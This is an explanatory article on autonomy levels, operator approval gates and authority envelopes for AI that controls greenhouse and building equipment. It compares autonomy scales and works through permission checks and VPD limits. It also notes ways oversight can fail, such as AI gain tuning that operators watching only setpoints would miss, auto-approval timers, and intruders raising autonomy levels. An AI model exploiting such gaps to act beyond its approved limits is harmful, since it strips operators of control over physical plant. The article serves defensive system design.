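# Autonomy levels and operator approval for AI that controls physical systems: design and attacks

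## Where an AI sits in a control system, and a four-level example

Operational technology (OT) means the computers, networks and devices that monitor and run physical equipment, such as the boilers in an office block, the pumps in a waterworks or the vents in a greenhouse. Most of it follows fixed rules that engineers wrote in advance, but AI systems have begun to adjust heating, cooling, irrigation and industrial processes. Many owners introduce the AI in stages. It first only monitors, then recommends actions, then acts within limits, and finally optimises freely. Each stage is an autonomy level, a named setting that defines what the AI may do without a person's decision. Some levels include an approval gate, where a proposed action waits until an authorised person accepts it.

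### One heated room

In a room with a radiator, a sensor measures an air temperature of 21 °C. The setpoint, the target value for the controller to maintain, is 24 °C. The controller, a small computer, subtracts the reading from the setpoint, gets an error of 3 °C and calculates how far to open the radiator valve. The valve is the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world. Hot water flows, the room warms, the sensor takes a new reading and the cycle repeats.

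The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) describes these parts in its 2023 guide to OT security. It calls this arrangement a closed loop because the output (a warmer room) feeds back into the input. In an open loop, the valve would follow a fixed setting regardless of the room's temperature, and in manual mode a person would turn it.

A common way to get from the error to the valve is the PID controller, short for proportional, integral and derivative:

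valve opening = Kp × error + Ki × accumulated error + Kd × rate of change of the error

Engineers call the three multipliers gains. Suppose Kp is 20% of valve travel per degree, so an error of 3 °C opens the valve 60%. When the room reaches 23 °C, this term has fallen to 20%, which may be just enough to balance the heat leaking through the walls. With Kp alone, the room would then stay one degree short. The Ki term corrects this because the accumulated error keeps growing and opens the valve further. The Kd term reduces the valve opening while the room is warming fast, which limits overshoot. The room responds slowly if the gains are too low, and the valve and temperature swing back and forth if they are too high.

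Loops can also be nested, with an outer loop choosing the setpoint and an inner loop holding it. NIST gives cycle times from milliseconds to minutes, and nobody could approve every valve movement at that pace. Operators and engineers instead work one layer up, using a human-machine interface, usually a screen, to change setpoints, control algorithms and the controller's parameters.

### Three places for an AI

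An AI can advise the person at that screen. It reads the sensor data and suggests 22 °C overnight, and nothing changes until somebody enters the new number. The *Great Lakes Greenhouses GIF Final Report*, from Ontario's electricity system operator (IESO), covers a commercial greenhouse project and lists a recommendation mode among the safety mechanisms, along with manual override and real-time monitoring. In the greenhouse platform *AgroNova*, the advice goes to a program instead. A language model offers suggestions based on outside weather data, and a gateway running deterministic control makes the final decision.

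The AI can also change the setpoint itself. For example, it writes 22 °C into the controller, and the PID loop brings the temperature to that value. A bad choice at least shows up as an unusual setpoint on the operator's screen.

The AI can also change the controller's own parameters, such as its gains, which is harder to spot. If it sets Kp far too high, the room may swing between 21 and 27 °C, but an operator who checks only setpoints will still see the correct target of 24 °C.

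CISA and ASD's ACSC, the American and Australian government cybersecurity agencies, make a similar distinction in their joint guidance on AI in OT. For passive systems, which only make recommendations, they suggest putting those recommendations through the plant's existing change-management process. They urge caution with active systems, which influence control directly, because problems can escalate before operators notice. Where an AI updates control logic, a wider category than gains, they want safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state to trigger human involvement.

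One system can occupy several of these places at once. IOGRUCloud, a platform for commercial greenhouses and indoor farms, both chooses setpoints and tunes gains. Its founder, Vakhnovskyi (2026), in *VPD-Centric Cascading Control with Neural Network Optimization for Energy-Efficient Climate Management*, sets out the design. Growers usually run separate loops for temperature and humidity, and the loops fight. A dehumidifier gives off heat, the temperature loop responds by cooling, and the energy goes to waste. Vakhnovskyi puts a single outer loop above both. Its target is vapour pressure deficit (VPD), the gap between the water vapour that the air could hold and the vapour it does hold, which governs how fast plants lose water:

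VPD = saturation pressure at the air temperature × (1 − relative humidity / 100)

Many pairs of temperature and humidity give the same VPD. Air at 25 °C and 60% humidity has a VPD of about 1.27 kilopascals, and so does air at 27 °C and about 64%. On a hot day the warmer pair may cost much less to maintain. An optimiser picks the cheapest pair that meets the VPD target within set temperature limits, and two inner PID loops hold the chosen values. A neural network with only 36 adjustable numbers takes seven inputs, including leaf temperature, carbon dioxide and light, and sets Kp, Ki and Kd within fixed bounds.

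Vakhnovskyi sketches a proof that the VPD error stays bounded as long as outside disturbances and the network's learning steps are bounded. The proof concerns only how well the system follows its VPD target, so it doesn't establish whether that target suits the crop.

His full system used 34% less heating and cooling energy than independent PID loops. A version with the same outer loop but fixed gains and no neural network used 22% less. By these figures, about two-thirds of the saving came from rearranging the loops, and a site could keep that part with the learning components switched off. The underlying data are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check either figure.

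### Field, edge and cloud

The parts of such a system are in different places, and an attacker can interfere with it in more than one of them. *Threat Modeling and Attack Surface Analysis of IoT-Enabled Controlled Environment Agriculture Systems* (Vakhnovskyi, 2026) divides the platform into three tiers.

The field tier holds the sensors and actuators, typically 20 to 40 sensors and 8 to 15 actuators in each climate zone. They exchange readings and commands with the controller over analogue wiring or through a field protocol such as Modbus or BACnet.

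The edge tier is the on-site computer, or edge controller, that runs the control logic and links the equipment to remote services. On IOGRUCloud, it stores the setpoints and automation rules, runs the gain-tuning network and checks the sensor data for anomalies. It has a hardware watchdog timer for safety resets. It can also work without the internet, so a broken connection does not stop the heating.

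The cloud tier collects data from all sites. It transfers what the system learns at one greenhouse to others, tests growing recipes on a digital twin (a simulated copy of a facility), and serves the dashboard and mobile app.

*Research on environmental regulation in facility agriculture* (2026) describes a similar system for greenhouses, in which a microcontroller gathers data, a forecasting network runs at the edge and a language model in the cloud helps correct control decisions. This design puts the language model closer to the equipment than CISA and ASD's ACSC expect. They place predictive models in the operational layers and language models typically in business networks, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. They also advise that language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT.

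Vakhnovskyi calls the edge controller the platform's most critical asset. It translates between the internet side and the equipment side, and it hosts the autonomy model. Anyone who controls it can access the setpoints, the gains and the rule for when a person has to be asked.

### Who is asking, and what they may do

A request to the edge controller might be to read a temperature, change a setpoint or raise the autonomy level. Authentication checks who or what sent the request, and authorisation checks whether that sender is allowed to do what it asks. IEEE's *Authorization* explains that authentication comes first and that a user who has proved their identity may still be refused. NIST defines authorisation in OT as a right or permission to access a system resource.

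Suppose a greenhouse technician logs in with a valid password, so authentication succeeds. The technician's account allows viewing temperatures and acknowledging alarms, but not switching the AI from recommending to acting. When the technician tries to make that switch, authorisation fails. A system that checked only the password would allow the change.

The AI also needs its own identity. CISA and ASD's ACSC want logs to record it separately from ordinary users and machines. If the AI borrows an operator's account, the controller cannot give it less authority than the operator has, and nobody reading the log can tell which of them changed the setpoint.

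Authorisation depends on authentication, which is often missing in the field tier. Vakhnovskyi's inventory of the platform's field connections lists no authentication or encryption for Modbus or BACnet/IP, the version of BACnet that runs over ordinary computer networks. A BACnet/IP air-conditioning unit will therefore take a new setpoint from any device on its part of the network. Analogue wiring carries only a voltage or a current, with no information about the sender. In the inventory, only OPC UA, an optional link between controllers, uses certificates and encryption.

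The weakness is also common outside greenhouses. According to MeriTalk, CISA wrote in February 2026 that many OT operators still use old protocols that lack basic authentication, although secure versions have existed for more than two decades.

### The four levels of IOGRUCloud

IOGRUCloud divides the AI's authority into four levels.

| Level | What the AI does | Who or what decides |
|---|---|---|
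| L1, observation | Detects anomalies and raises alerts | A person decides whether to respond |
| L2, recommendation | Analyses patterns and proposes actions, with a confidence score | The operator decides |
| L3, bounded autonomy | Adjusts setpoints within guardrails | The AI acts and the system logs it |
| L4, full optimisation | Optimises using the digital twin and lessons from other sites | The AI acts, with full scope |

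In the heated room, an AI at L1 would warn that the temperature has been 19 °C for half an hour with the valve fully open. At L2 it would propose lowering the setpoint to 22 °C overnight, and the operator would accept or refuse. At L3 it would make that change itself if 22 °C was within the permitted range, and record it. At L4 it would choose whatever setpoint its optimisation produced.

A person approves each action only at L2. L1 has no action to approve. At L3, somebody sets limits in advance, and the AI acts within them without approval. These limits form an authority envelope, which is the set of variables, ranges, rates and conditions within which the AI may act at a given level. L4 removes those limits. The optimiser's own minimum and maximum temperatures may still apply, but they are part of the same software that picks the setpoint, so they are a weak substitute for a limit outside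 it.

Owners have good reasons to raise the autonomy level. The company reports that monitoring work at a 120,000-square-foot site in Illinois fell from 480 hours a month to 80 as the site went from L1 to L3. Waiting for a person can also kill a crop. Vakhnovskyi estimates that when irrigation stops, plants in rockwool last 6 to 24 hours, but aeroponic plants, whose roots hang in misted air, last only minutes.

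Moving straight from L1 to L4, though, skips three safeguards: the operator's approval, the limits on the AI's actions, and the track record the AI would have built while people could still refuse its proposals or confine its actions. A hurried owner could make that change deliberately, and so could an intruder. Vakhnovskyi's threat model includes an unprotected interface that would allow an intruder to do so.

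The four short definitions also omit gains, although L3 covers "setpoint adjustment" and the gain-tuning network changes gains continually. Read literally, the scheme would let the AI change how the equipment responds to a setpoint without asking the operator, even if the operator at L2 approved every setpoint.

Vakhnovskyi is the sole author of all three 2026 papers that describe the platform. The company's published figures are inconsistent, with 14 greenhouses and a 23% energy saving reported in one place, and more than 30 facilities and a 30–38% saving in another. The threat model covers only one vendor's architecture, and its planned expert review was unfinished at publication. IOGRUCloud is therefore a useful example of how such a scheme can be designed, but much weaker evidence that the scheme works.

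Anyone who puts an AI in charge of physical equipment in stages has to work out how to design the levels, limits and approvals so that the AI's authority grows only as far as the evidence justifies. They also have to work out how an intruder, a false reading or a forgotten connection could raise the level or get a command to the equipment without approval.

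## How scales of autonomy define a level

Since the 1970s, engineers have developed scales that describe in a few steps how much a machine does by itself. The four greenhouse levels are one vendor's version. Some scales are based on who makes each decision, and others on who takes over after a failure or how much harm a mistake could do, so a "level 3" on one scale may have little in common with a "level 3" on another.

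### Approval and veto on the ten-level scale

Graduated scales of automation began under the sea. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people control remote vehicles and their mechanical arms. Computers were becoming small and cheap enough to take over part of the work, such as unscrewing a nut while the operator watched. The scale describes how the person and the computer divide a task, and it usually appears in this form:

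| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person only if asked |
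| 9 | Acts, and tells the person only if it decides to |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Suppose the AI in the heated room plans to lower the setpoint from 24 °C to 20 °C at two in the morning, while the operator is asleep. At level 5 it sends the proposal and waits for approval, so the room stays at 24 °C. At level 6 it announces the change, allows ten minutes for a veto and then cools the room. A missing reply therefore blocks the change at level 5 but allows it at level 6, whether the operator is asleep or the network connection is lost.

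An approval gate belongs at level 5. If a designer adds a timer that automatically approves unanswered proposals, the system is at level 6, even if the button is still labeled "approve".

The greenhouse's L2, where the AI proposes and the operator decides, could be level 4 or level 5. At level 4 the operator enters the new setpoint by hand, so the AI needs no permission to write to the equipment. At level 5 the AI, or software acting for it, has that permission and uses it after the operator clicks to approve. An intruder who takes over the AI therefore gains much more at level 5. The greenhouse's L3, where the AI acts and the system logs it, is also ambiguous. It is at level 7 if the system messages the operator about every change, and closer to level 8 if the operator has to open the log to find out.

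### Rating four functions separately

A single ten-step scale treats the machine as doing one job. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) splits that job into four functions, each rated separately from low to high: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action.

This brings out differences that the older scale misses. Two greenhouses could both be at level 5 on the ten-level scale because the operator approves every change. In the first, the AI reads 40 sensors, forecasts the night's humidity and proposes a setting. In the second, the operator walks round with a hand-held meter and types in the readings, and the AI proposes a setting from those. The second operator has seen the plants and taken the measurements, while the first may have nothing to check the proposal against except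 data that the AI collected and interpreted. Approval is therefore probably a weaker check in the first greenhouse.

National Highways' *Connected and Autonomous Plant Autonomy Capability Levels*, a scale for construction machinery, uses a similar split. It has separate scores for how far a machine observes, understands, decides and acts, plus a fifth for responsibility. The scores form a profile, so a machine can score high on observing and low on deciding.

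More ratings do not guarantee a better prediction of what people will do. In a reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning agreed that models based on stages of human information processing may not describe how operators behave in complex systems, and they wrote of a "frustrating discrepancy" between the models' predictions and real life. A rating of this kind can therefore record that a person is supposed to decide, but it is weak evidence that the person will decide well.

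### Operating conditions and fallback

SAE J3016, the vehicle industry's standard for driving automation, has six levels, numbered 0 to 5. It ties them to an operating domain, the conditions the system was designed for, such as motorways in dry weather. It also specifies who or what is responsible for fallback, which means taking over when the system fails or leaves its domain.

At level 2 the car steers and controls its speed, but the driver has to watch the road throughout. At level 3 the car does all the driving inside its domain, and a person must be ready to take over when the car signals. At level 4 the car has to reach a safe state without help, for example by pulling over. At level 5 the domain is unrestricted.

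Both additions are useful for a greenhouse. An owner could state that the AI may set temperatures only while the outside air is between −10 and 35 °C and at least two sensors in each zone agree. If a sensor fails at night, the AI is outside its domain and the fallback takes over, which might be a technician on call or a plain PID loop holding 20 °C. The greenhouse's four short definitions specify neither the conditions nor the fallback.

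The analogy with cars has limits, though. A car can usually stop at the roadside, but a greenhouse in January cannot safely stop heating, so its fallback has to keep working for as long as the fault lasts. Borghesan, Zagorowska and Mercangöz also point out in *Unmanned and Autonomous Systems* that vehicle scales expect a person to take over from the machine, whereas a remotely operated plant loses all human supervision when its connection fails. They write that either an autonomous system then has to take over from the operators, or an on-site safety system has to pause the process or shut it down.

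### Six levels for industrial plants

*The autonomous industrial plant* (Gamer, Hoernicke and colleagues, 2020) adapted the six-level pattern used for cars to the process industries, which include chemical plants. This scale comes from the engineering company ABB, whose *5 potential levels of automation for the autonomous mine of the future* explains that the levels are based mainly on the scope of the automated task and the role of the human. Vakhnovskyi adapted the scale for the greenhouse platform.

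| Level | What the system does | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Has no autonomy, though basic automation may run | Operate the plant |
| 1 | Supports decisions or gives remote assistance | Decide and remain in control |
| 2 | Takes control in specific circumstances, on request and for a limited time | Monitor and set the targets |
| 3 | Takes control in certain situations and raises problems | Confirm solutions or act as the fallback |
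| 4 | Has full control in certain situations | Supervise |
| 5 | Makes all decisions and takes all actions | May be absent |

The heated room with its PID loop would be at level 0 here, although nobody touches the valve. The scale measures how much of the operator's judgement the system has taken over, and holding a fixed setpoint takes over very little. At level 2, the operator hands over control for a limited time, so the system's control can expire without anyone ending it. The greenhouse scheme lost this time limit, and its L3, as defined, continues until someone lowers it.

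Gamer and Isaksson presented the scale in a 2018 opinion piece, *Autonomous systems*, as a work in progress to encourage discussion. It is best read as a supplier's proposal for a common vocabulary.

The scale was not intended to give a whole plant a single level. Gamer and colleagues argue that engineering and operations may be at different levels, and that within operations the control room, maintenance and production planning may each need their own level. Borghesan and colleagues give the example of a plant whose three units run at levels 0, 3 and 5 under a plantwide controller at level 3. The average level of the units is about 2.7, which does not accurately describe any of them.

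They also doubt that an owner can always move up such a scale one step at a time. As automation spreads, fewer operators look after more units and respond only to the most critical upsets. People who are less engaged with the plant may respond less effectively, so an owner could reach a point where the next small step won't work.

### Roles and permissions for AI agents

Recent scales cover AI agents, which plan tasks and act through software tools. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, define each level by the user's role:

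- **Level 1, operator:** the user plans the work and calls on the agent for help.
- **Level 2, collaborator:** both plan and act, and the user can take over at any time.
- **Level 3, consultant:** the agent leads and asks for the user's expertise and preferences.
- **Level 4, approver:** the agent involves the user only in specified situations, such as risky ones.
- **Level 5, observer:** the user watches and can do little beyond an emergency stop.

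They treat the level as a design choice. They describe how one imaginary agent, with the same tools and the same request for a report on the economic impact of generative AI, could work at different levels. At level 2, the user can take over a search that has gone wrong. At level 3, the user can pause the agent and ask for changes, but may have no way to take direct control. That may be acceptable for a report, but the owner of a boiler would want manual control at every level, so a site that adopts this scale should add manual control wherever the scale leaves it out.

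The name "approver" is also easy to misread. Approvers at level 4 see only the exceptions, so an agent that needs approval for every action is near the bottom of this scale. Feng and colleagues also allow the user to be another AI, so one program could approve another's actions and still meet the definition, whereas an approval gate requires an authorised person.

Their distinction between autonomy and agency is also especially useful for physical equipment. Autonomy is how far an agent runs without its user, while agency depends on what its tools let it do. An AI that moves one roof vent all night without supervision has high autonomy and little agency. An AI that can control the boiler, lights and fertiliser pumps, but asks before every change, has low autonomy and much more agency. The second AI can do far more damage if its approval gate fails, even though it looks safer on an autonomy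 scale.

Zheng, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Capability from Permission*, build a whole scheme on a related distinction. The authors, who work at ExxonMobil, object that scales modelled on self-driving cars often merge what a system can do with what it may do. They use two five-level scales. Capability runs from C1, a model that returns a result when called, to C5, an agent able to run an entire operation. Permission has these steps:

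- **A1, "hands on":** a person calls the agent for one bounded task at a time.
- **A2, "instructions on":** the agent advises and people carry out the actions.
- **A3, "eyes on":** the agent acts under supervision, and each action needs approval, a way to undo it or some other means of limiting the harm.
- **A4, "mind on":** people set goals and limits in advance but do not approve individual steps.
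- **A5, "mind off":** people set policies and the agent makes the decisions.

Reviewers first assess the agent's capability, which caps its permission level. They then ask whether the risk is acceptable at a given permission level, and choose a lower one if it isn't. If even A1 is too risky, the developers have to redesign the system. A very capable agent can therefore end up with permission only to advise. Zheng and colleagues expect most applications to stay between A1 and A3.

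Lowering an AI's permission does not reduce its capabilities, so anyone who can raise the permission again can use everything the AI can do.

The scheme fits conventional control less well. The greenhouse's small gain-tuning network does not reason or plan as C2 and above require, so it would be at C1, which allows no permission above A1. Yet its job is to adjust gains continually without anyone calling it. It may be reasonable to give a narrow system with tight limits more freedom than a more capable one with loose limits. Zheng and colleagues accept that principle, but their cap on permission works against it. Their worked example is also a data-engineering agent, though they do discuss physical equipment when they explain reversibility. They treat a change to stored source code as reversible and an agent's commands to an industrial chemical process as irreversible.

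### What happens if the AI is wrong

The same command can be harmless in one place and dangerous in another, so some schemes build the consequences into the level. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*, do this for heating, ventilation and air conditioning. They sort systems into four classes of responsibility:

- **Advisory:** the model recommends, and a person decides and acts.
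- **Reviewed output:** the model produces code, a report or a set of parameters, and a person reviews it before use.
- **Autonomous, low risk:** the model issues commands without approval where little is at stake, such as comfort setpoints.
- **Autonomous, high risk:** the model issues commands without approval where safety is at stake, such as emergency ventilation or an emergency boiler shutdown.

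The review covers 66 peer-reviewed studies. None gave a language model unsupervised control in a high-risk role, and only four gave a model autonomous control in a low-risk role. Of the 15 studies on control and optimisation, 12 used only simulation. The 66 studies included four pilots and no sustained operational deployment.

The best evidence of real-world control comes from a trial with 30 office workers. Over about seven and a half weeks in two periods, a language model that received sensor data and the workers' comfort feedback cut energy use by 47.9%. The trial also shows how much these classes depend on judgement. The review describes the model as issuing setpoints in a working office, but classes the trial as human-in-the-loop, with the occupants' feedback as a safeguard, rather than including it among its four autonomous cases. A worker's complaint about the cold can influence the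 next setpoint, but that is different from approving a setpoint before it takes effect. A stricter reader might count the trial as autonomous and low risk.

Neubauer and colleagues acknowledge that one person did all the classifying. They also left out preprints and vendors' demonstrations, and their search stopped at the end of March 2026. Their finding of no high-risk autonomy therefore applies only to published research on language models up to that date. It does not rule out such systems in industry or cover other kinds of AI controller.

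The classes also need a local assessment. A wrong temperature makes office workers uncomfortable, but in a greenhouse it could ruin a grower's crop. An owner who copied the label "low risk" from the office to the greenhouse would be relying on a judgement about office workers' comfort.

### One AI on three scales

For example, a greenhouse AI might adjust the temperature setpoint between 18 and 24 °C by itself and send the operator a message each time. It may also propose lighting changes, but it needs the operator's approval before making them. An operator is on duty and can reverse any temperature change.

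| Scale | Level | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 7 for temperature, 5 for lighting | It acts and then reports on one, and waits for approval on the other |
| Feng and colleagues | 4 out of 5 | It runs by itself and stops for one specified kind of change |
| Zheng and colleagues | A3 out of A5 | It acts under supervision, with approval for lighting and an undo for temperature |

The same AI is near the top of one five-level scale and in the middle of the other, and it needs two entries on the ten-level scale. On the greenhouse's own scale, it would be at L3 for temperature and L2 for lighting. If the operator went home at night and nobody watched the temperature changes, the AI would probably have to move to A4 on Zheng and colleagues' scale, even though its software would be the same.

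If the permissions were swapped, so that the AI changed the lighting freely but asked before changing the temperature, the two single-number ratings could stay at 4 and A3, even though the arrangement would be very different for the plants and the electricity bill.

### One number or several

The main objection to single-number levels is that they hide which functions the AI controls. They can also hide a severe risk among mild ones. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (Liu, Saxena and Asthana, 2026) addresses this second problem by scoring an agent from 1 to 3 on twelve dimensions, including its autonomy, the reversibility of its actions and the scale of potential harm. Suppose an AI scores 3 for reversibility, because its actions cannot be undone, and 1 for everything else. Its average is only about 1.17, but a single 3 puts it in the highest of the framework's three risk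 tiers.

This prevents averaging from hiding the problem, but it puts so many systems in the top tier that Liu and colleagues lose much of the ability to compare them. A "continuous autonomous feedback loop" scores 3 on another dimension, so an AI that keeps adjusting the heating in a corridor would be in the same tier as one that runs a chemical reactor.

Zheng and colleagues want few levels with clear meanings, because lawyers and risk staff assess autonomy alongside engineers, and people may apply a complicated scheme inconsistently or ignore it. Their experience is of corporate reviews, but the argument seems even stronger in a control room. A twelve-part profile would not help an operator who is facing an alarm and needs to know immediately whether the AI is acting or waiting.

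This is a good argument for short labels, but it doesn't require a single label for the whole site. The operator's screen could show "Temperature: AI acts, 18–24 °C" and "Lighting: AI asks first", which is quick to read and still shows that the AI needs approval for one function and not the other. If managers also want an overall figure, the highest level of any function is a safer choice than the average. The software should still enforce each function's own level. Otherwise, setting the greenhouse to L3 so that the AI can adjust the heating would also let it change the lights without asking.

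## Writing down what the AI may change at each level

To enforce L3, an edge controller needs rules that a program can check, and a phrase like "acts within limits" is too vague for that. The rules must specify which settings the AI may write, how far and how fast it may move them, and what conditions must hold in the greenhouse at the time.

Ordinary language is too imprecise for specifying what the AI may change. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) gives the example of asking an AI to handle someone's travel, which sets no spending limit and leaves open whether the AI may buy a non-refundable ticket. "Keep the tomatoes comfortable" is equally vague. Even an exact number is a weak limit if it appears only in the AI's instructions. The review *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems* concludes that prompts alone cannot enforce setpoint limits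 or the capacity of heating and cooling equipment. The limits have to be stored as data, and software outside the AI has to check each command against them.

### The parts of an authority envelope

A complete envelope has seven parts. Apart from the temperature range, the figures here are only illustrative.

| Part | What it fixes | Example for air temperature at L3 |
|---|---|---|
| Writable variables | The settings the AI may change | The temperature setpoint in zone 3 |
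| Range | The lowest and highest values | 22 to 26 °C |
| Rate of change | The largest step and the wait between steps | 0.5 °C, then 30 minutes |
| Cumulative change | The total of all steps in a period | 3 °C a day, counting moves up and down |
| Forbidden actions | Changes the AI may never make at this level | Moving the crop to its next growth stage |
| Conditions of validity | What must be true for the limits to apply | Two sensors agree to within 0.5 °C |
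| Fallback | What takes over when the limits no longer apply | A PID loop holding 24 °C, with an alarm to the technician |

In *Narrow and Deep*, Joo and Kim (2026) tried most of these checks on a real air-handling plant that keeps a test chamber very dry. Language models changed setpoints while the plant was running, but every command first went through fixed code. That code checked whether the setpoint was on the list for that run, whether the value was in range and whether a person had recently changed anything on the plant. It then checked the step size, the hourly and cumulative change, and the waiting time.

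The layer refused 25 of the 61 commands that reached it. Fifteen named a setpoint that was not on the list, nine went over the cumulative limit and one was too large a step. A guard that checked only the list and the range would have let ten of them through. The refusal rate means little, because nobody had told the models which setpoint they could use or what its limits were, and they had to find out by being refused. The models still brought the temperature or humidity into its target band in 12 of the 14 runs, so the limits left them room to do the job.

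The conditions of validity are the easiest part to leave out. Eide and Holt (2026), in *ARC*, propose tying each permission to one robot, one class of task and one site, so permission to work alone in a warehouse does not extend to a care home. The same idea applies to a greenhouse, where limits that suit mature tomatoes in zone 3 may be wrong for seedlings in zone 4. Copying the file from one zone to the other would apply those limits where nobody has checked them. Eide and Holt also allow less autonomy to systems that learn from a whole fleet, unless each site controls its own updates. IOGRUCloud transfers what it learns between sites, so the model version could reasonably be one of the conditions.

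### The permission test

The software can combine most of these parts into one yes-or-no test:

allow(L, a, x) = writable AND range AND step AND total AND conditions

L is the autonomy level and a is the proposed action, meaning a setting and its new value. The plant state, x, includes the sensor readings, the current setpoint, the recipe and the record of recent changes. A recipe is the grower's set of target values for the crop. For temperature at L3, the five terms are:

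- writable: the setting is on the list for level L and the action is not forbidden
- range: |new value − recipe value| ≤ 2 °C
- step: |new value − current value| ≤ 0.5 °C, and 30 minutes have passed since the last step
- total: today's earlier changes + |new value − current value| ≤ 3 °C
- conditions: the sensors agree, and any other stated conditions hold

Suppose the recipe is 24 °C, the setpoint is now 25 °C, and the AI has already made 1.5 °C of changes today, with its last step an hour ago. If it requests 25.5 °C, the setpoint would be 1.5 °C from the recipe, the step would be 0.5 °C and the daily total would be 2 °C, so the request is allowed if the sensors agree. A request for 26.5 °C would fail the range and step limits. At L2 the list of writable settings is empty, so even the request for 25.5 °C fails and goes to the operator as a proposal.

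The software should also reject changes to any setting missing from the list. In *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents*, Shajari (2026) applies this rule to actions with real consequences, so the software refuses any that the envelope does not expressly permit. Without the rule, the AI could change any setting the designer forgot to list.

Shajari also explains why the test has to run at the last moment. Suppose the AI's request passes at noon and waits in a queue, and the operator lowers the level to L2 at 12:05. If the software doesn't check again, the command still goes out under authority that the AI no longer has. Shajari proposes numbering each version of the AI's authority and rejecting any command that carries an old number.

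The designer also has to decide what happens after an action is refused. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026) defines an envelope as the set of actions that pass every test. An AI acts freely inside the envelope, asks at the boundary, and either escalates or does nothing outside it. In a greenhouse, a person might still approve the refused action through an approval gate, but something has to keep controlling the greenhouse in the meantime. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) requires that a certified fallback control the building after every refusal.

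Another option is to reduce the request until it fits the limits. *From Intents to Actions* (2026), which concerns communication networks, reduces each change to the smallest of the change requested, the maximum step, the remaining budget and the distance to each end of the range. A request for a 2 °C rise would become a 0.5 °C rise. Read literally, the formula would prevent a setpoint at the top of its range from moving at all, even down, because its distance from the top is zero. The software should count only the distance to the end that the setpoint is moving towards.

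A cumulative limit can cause the same problem. If the AI raises the setpoint to 26 °C and has then used up its 3 °C of changes for the day, it cannot lower the setpoint back to 24 °C. The limit could exempt changes that move the setpoint towards the recipe, or the fallback could make those changes. In Joo and Kim's trial, the test program restored the original setpoint after every run.

### The limits at L3

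Vakhnovskyi (2026), in *IOGRUCloud*, gives these limits for the greenhouse platform's L3:

| Setting | What the AI may change without approval |
|---|---|
| Temperature | ±2 °C from the recipe |
| Humidity | ±5% from the recipe |
| Irrigation volume | ±20% |
| Nutrient conductivity | ±0.3 mS/cm from the recipe |
| Day length | Nothing |
| Growth stage | Nothing |

Conductivity, in millisiemens per centimetre, indicates how concentrated the dissolved fertiliser is. Day length is how many hours of light the crop receives. The growth stage is the phase, such as flowering, whose programme the system is running.

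Vakhnovskyi forbids changes to the last two because their effects on the plant are irreversible. At L3 nobody approves a change beforehand, so the operator has to notice a mistake in the log and undo it, which only restores the old number in the controller. If the AI has set 26 °C, going back to 24 °C cools the room again and the crop has probably lost little. But a mistake in the light schedule can do damage that restoring the old schedule does not repair. Cannabis needs about 12 hours of darkness a night to flower. In the threat model, Vakhnovskyi estimates that two or three nights of interrupted darkness can make the plants produce pollen, which leaves seeds in the flowers and destroys 90–95% of their value.

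Whether an action is reversible also depends on how long it lasts. A crop may recover from one day with 20% less water but not from a month of it, and the table sets no time limit. Designers could add one by making each deviation expire after, say, 12 hours. The setpoint would then return to the recipe unless the AI made a new request and passed the test again.

The table covers six settings. It omits the platform's carbon dioxide injection, which can injure workers in a sealed room, and the gains of its PID loops, which the platform changes continually. Under a rule that blocks any unlisted change, the AI could not change carbon dioxide injection at L3, and the gain-tuning network would need its own entry. The threat model recommends a limit on how fast the gains may change, enforced close to the actuator and independently of the network that chooses them.

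### Temperature and humidity together

Each limit in the table applies to one setting, but plants respond to combinations. The vapour pressure deficit (VPD), which governs how fast plants lose water, depends on both temperature and humidity. Its formula multiplies the saturation pressure by (1 − relative humidity / 100), and Vakhnovskyi calculates the saturation pressure from the air temperature:

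saturation pressure = 0.61094 × exp(17.625 × T / (T + 243.04))

T is in °C and the pressure is in kilopascals (kPa). With a recipe of 24 °C and 55% relative humidity, the saturation pressure is 2.98 kPa, and the VPD is 45% of that, or 1.34 kPa.

If ±5% means five percentage points, the AI may choose any temperature from 22 to 26 °C and any humidity from 50 to 60%. These are the four corners of what it may do:

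| Temperature | Humidity | VPD | Difference from recipe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 °C | 60% | 1.06 kPa | −0.28 kPa |
| 22 °C | 50% | 1.32 kPa | −0.02 kPa |
| 26 °C | 60% | 1.34 kPa | 0.00 kPa |
| 26 °C | 50% | 1.68 kPa | +0.34 kPa |

Warmer air can hold more water, which raises the VPD, and moister air has less room left, which lowers it. If temperature and humidity rise together, the two effects nearly cancel. If one rises while the other falls, they add up, and the VPD ends up 21% below the recipe or 25% above it. A program that checked the two settings separately would accept all four corners. (If ±5% means five per cent of 55, the extremes are slightly milder, at 1.11 and 1.60 kPa.)

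Vakhnovskyi reports that the standard deviation of VPD, which measures how much it varies, was 0.04–0.08 kPa with the platform running and 0.15–0.25 kPa under the controllers it replaced. The permitted rise of 0.34 kPa is at least four times the platform's standard deviation and also larger than the old controllers'. The standard deviation wouldn't reveal the problem either, because it would be very low in a room held steadily at 1.68 kPa.

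The optimiser's VPD target should rule out the two bad corners in normal operation, but that constraint is part of the program that the limits are supposed to check. In the paper's Nevada case study, Vakhnovskyi writes that 25.5 °C and 52% humidity gives the same VPD as 24 °C and 55%, but by the paper's own equations it gives 1.56 kPa, which is 0.22 kPa too high. Matching the recipe at 25.5 °C would take about 59% humidity. The mistaken pair is within both L3 limits, so they would not catch it.

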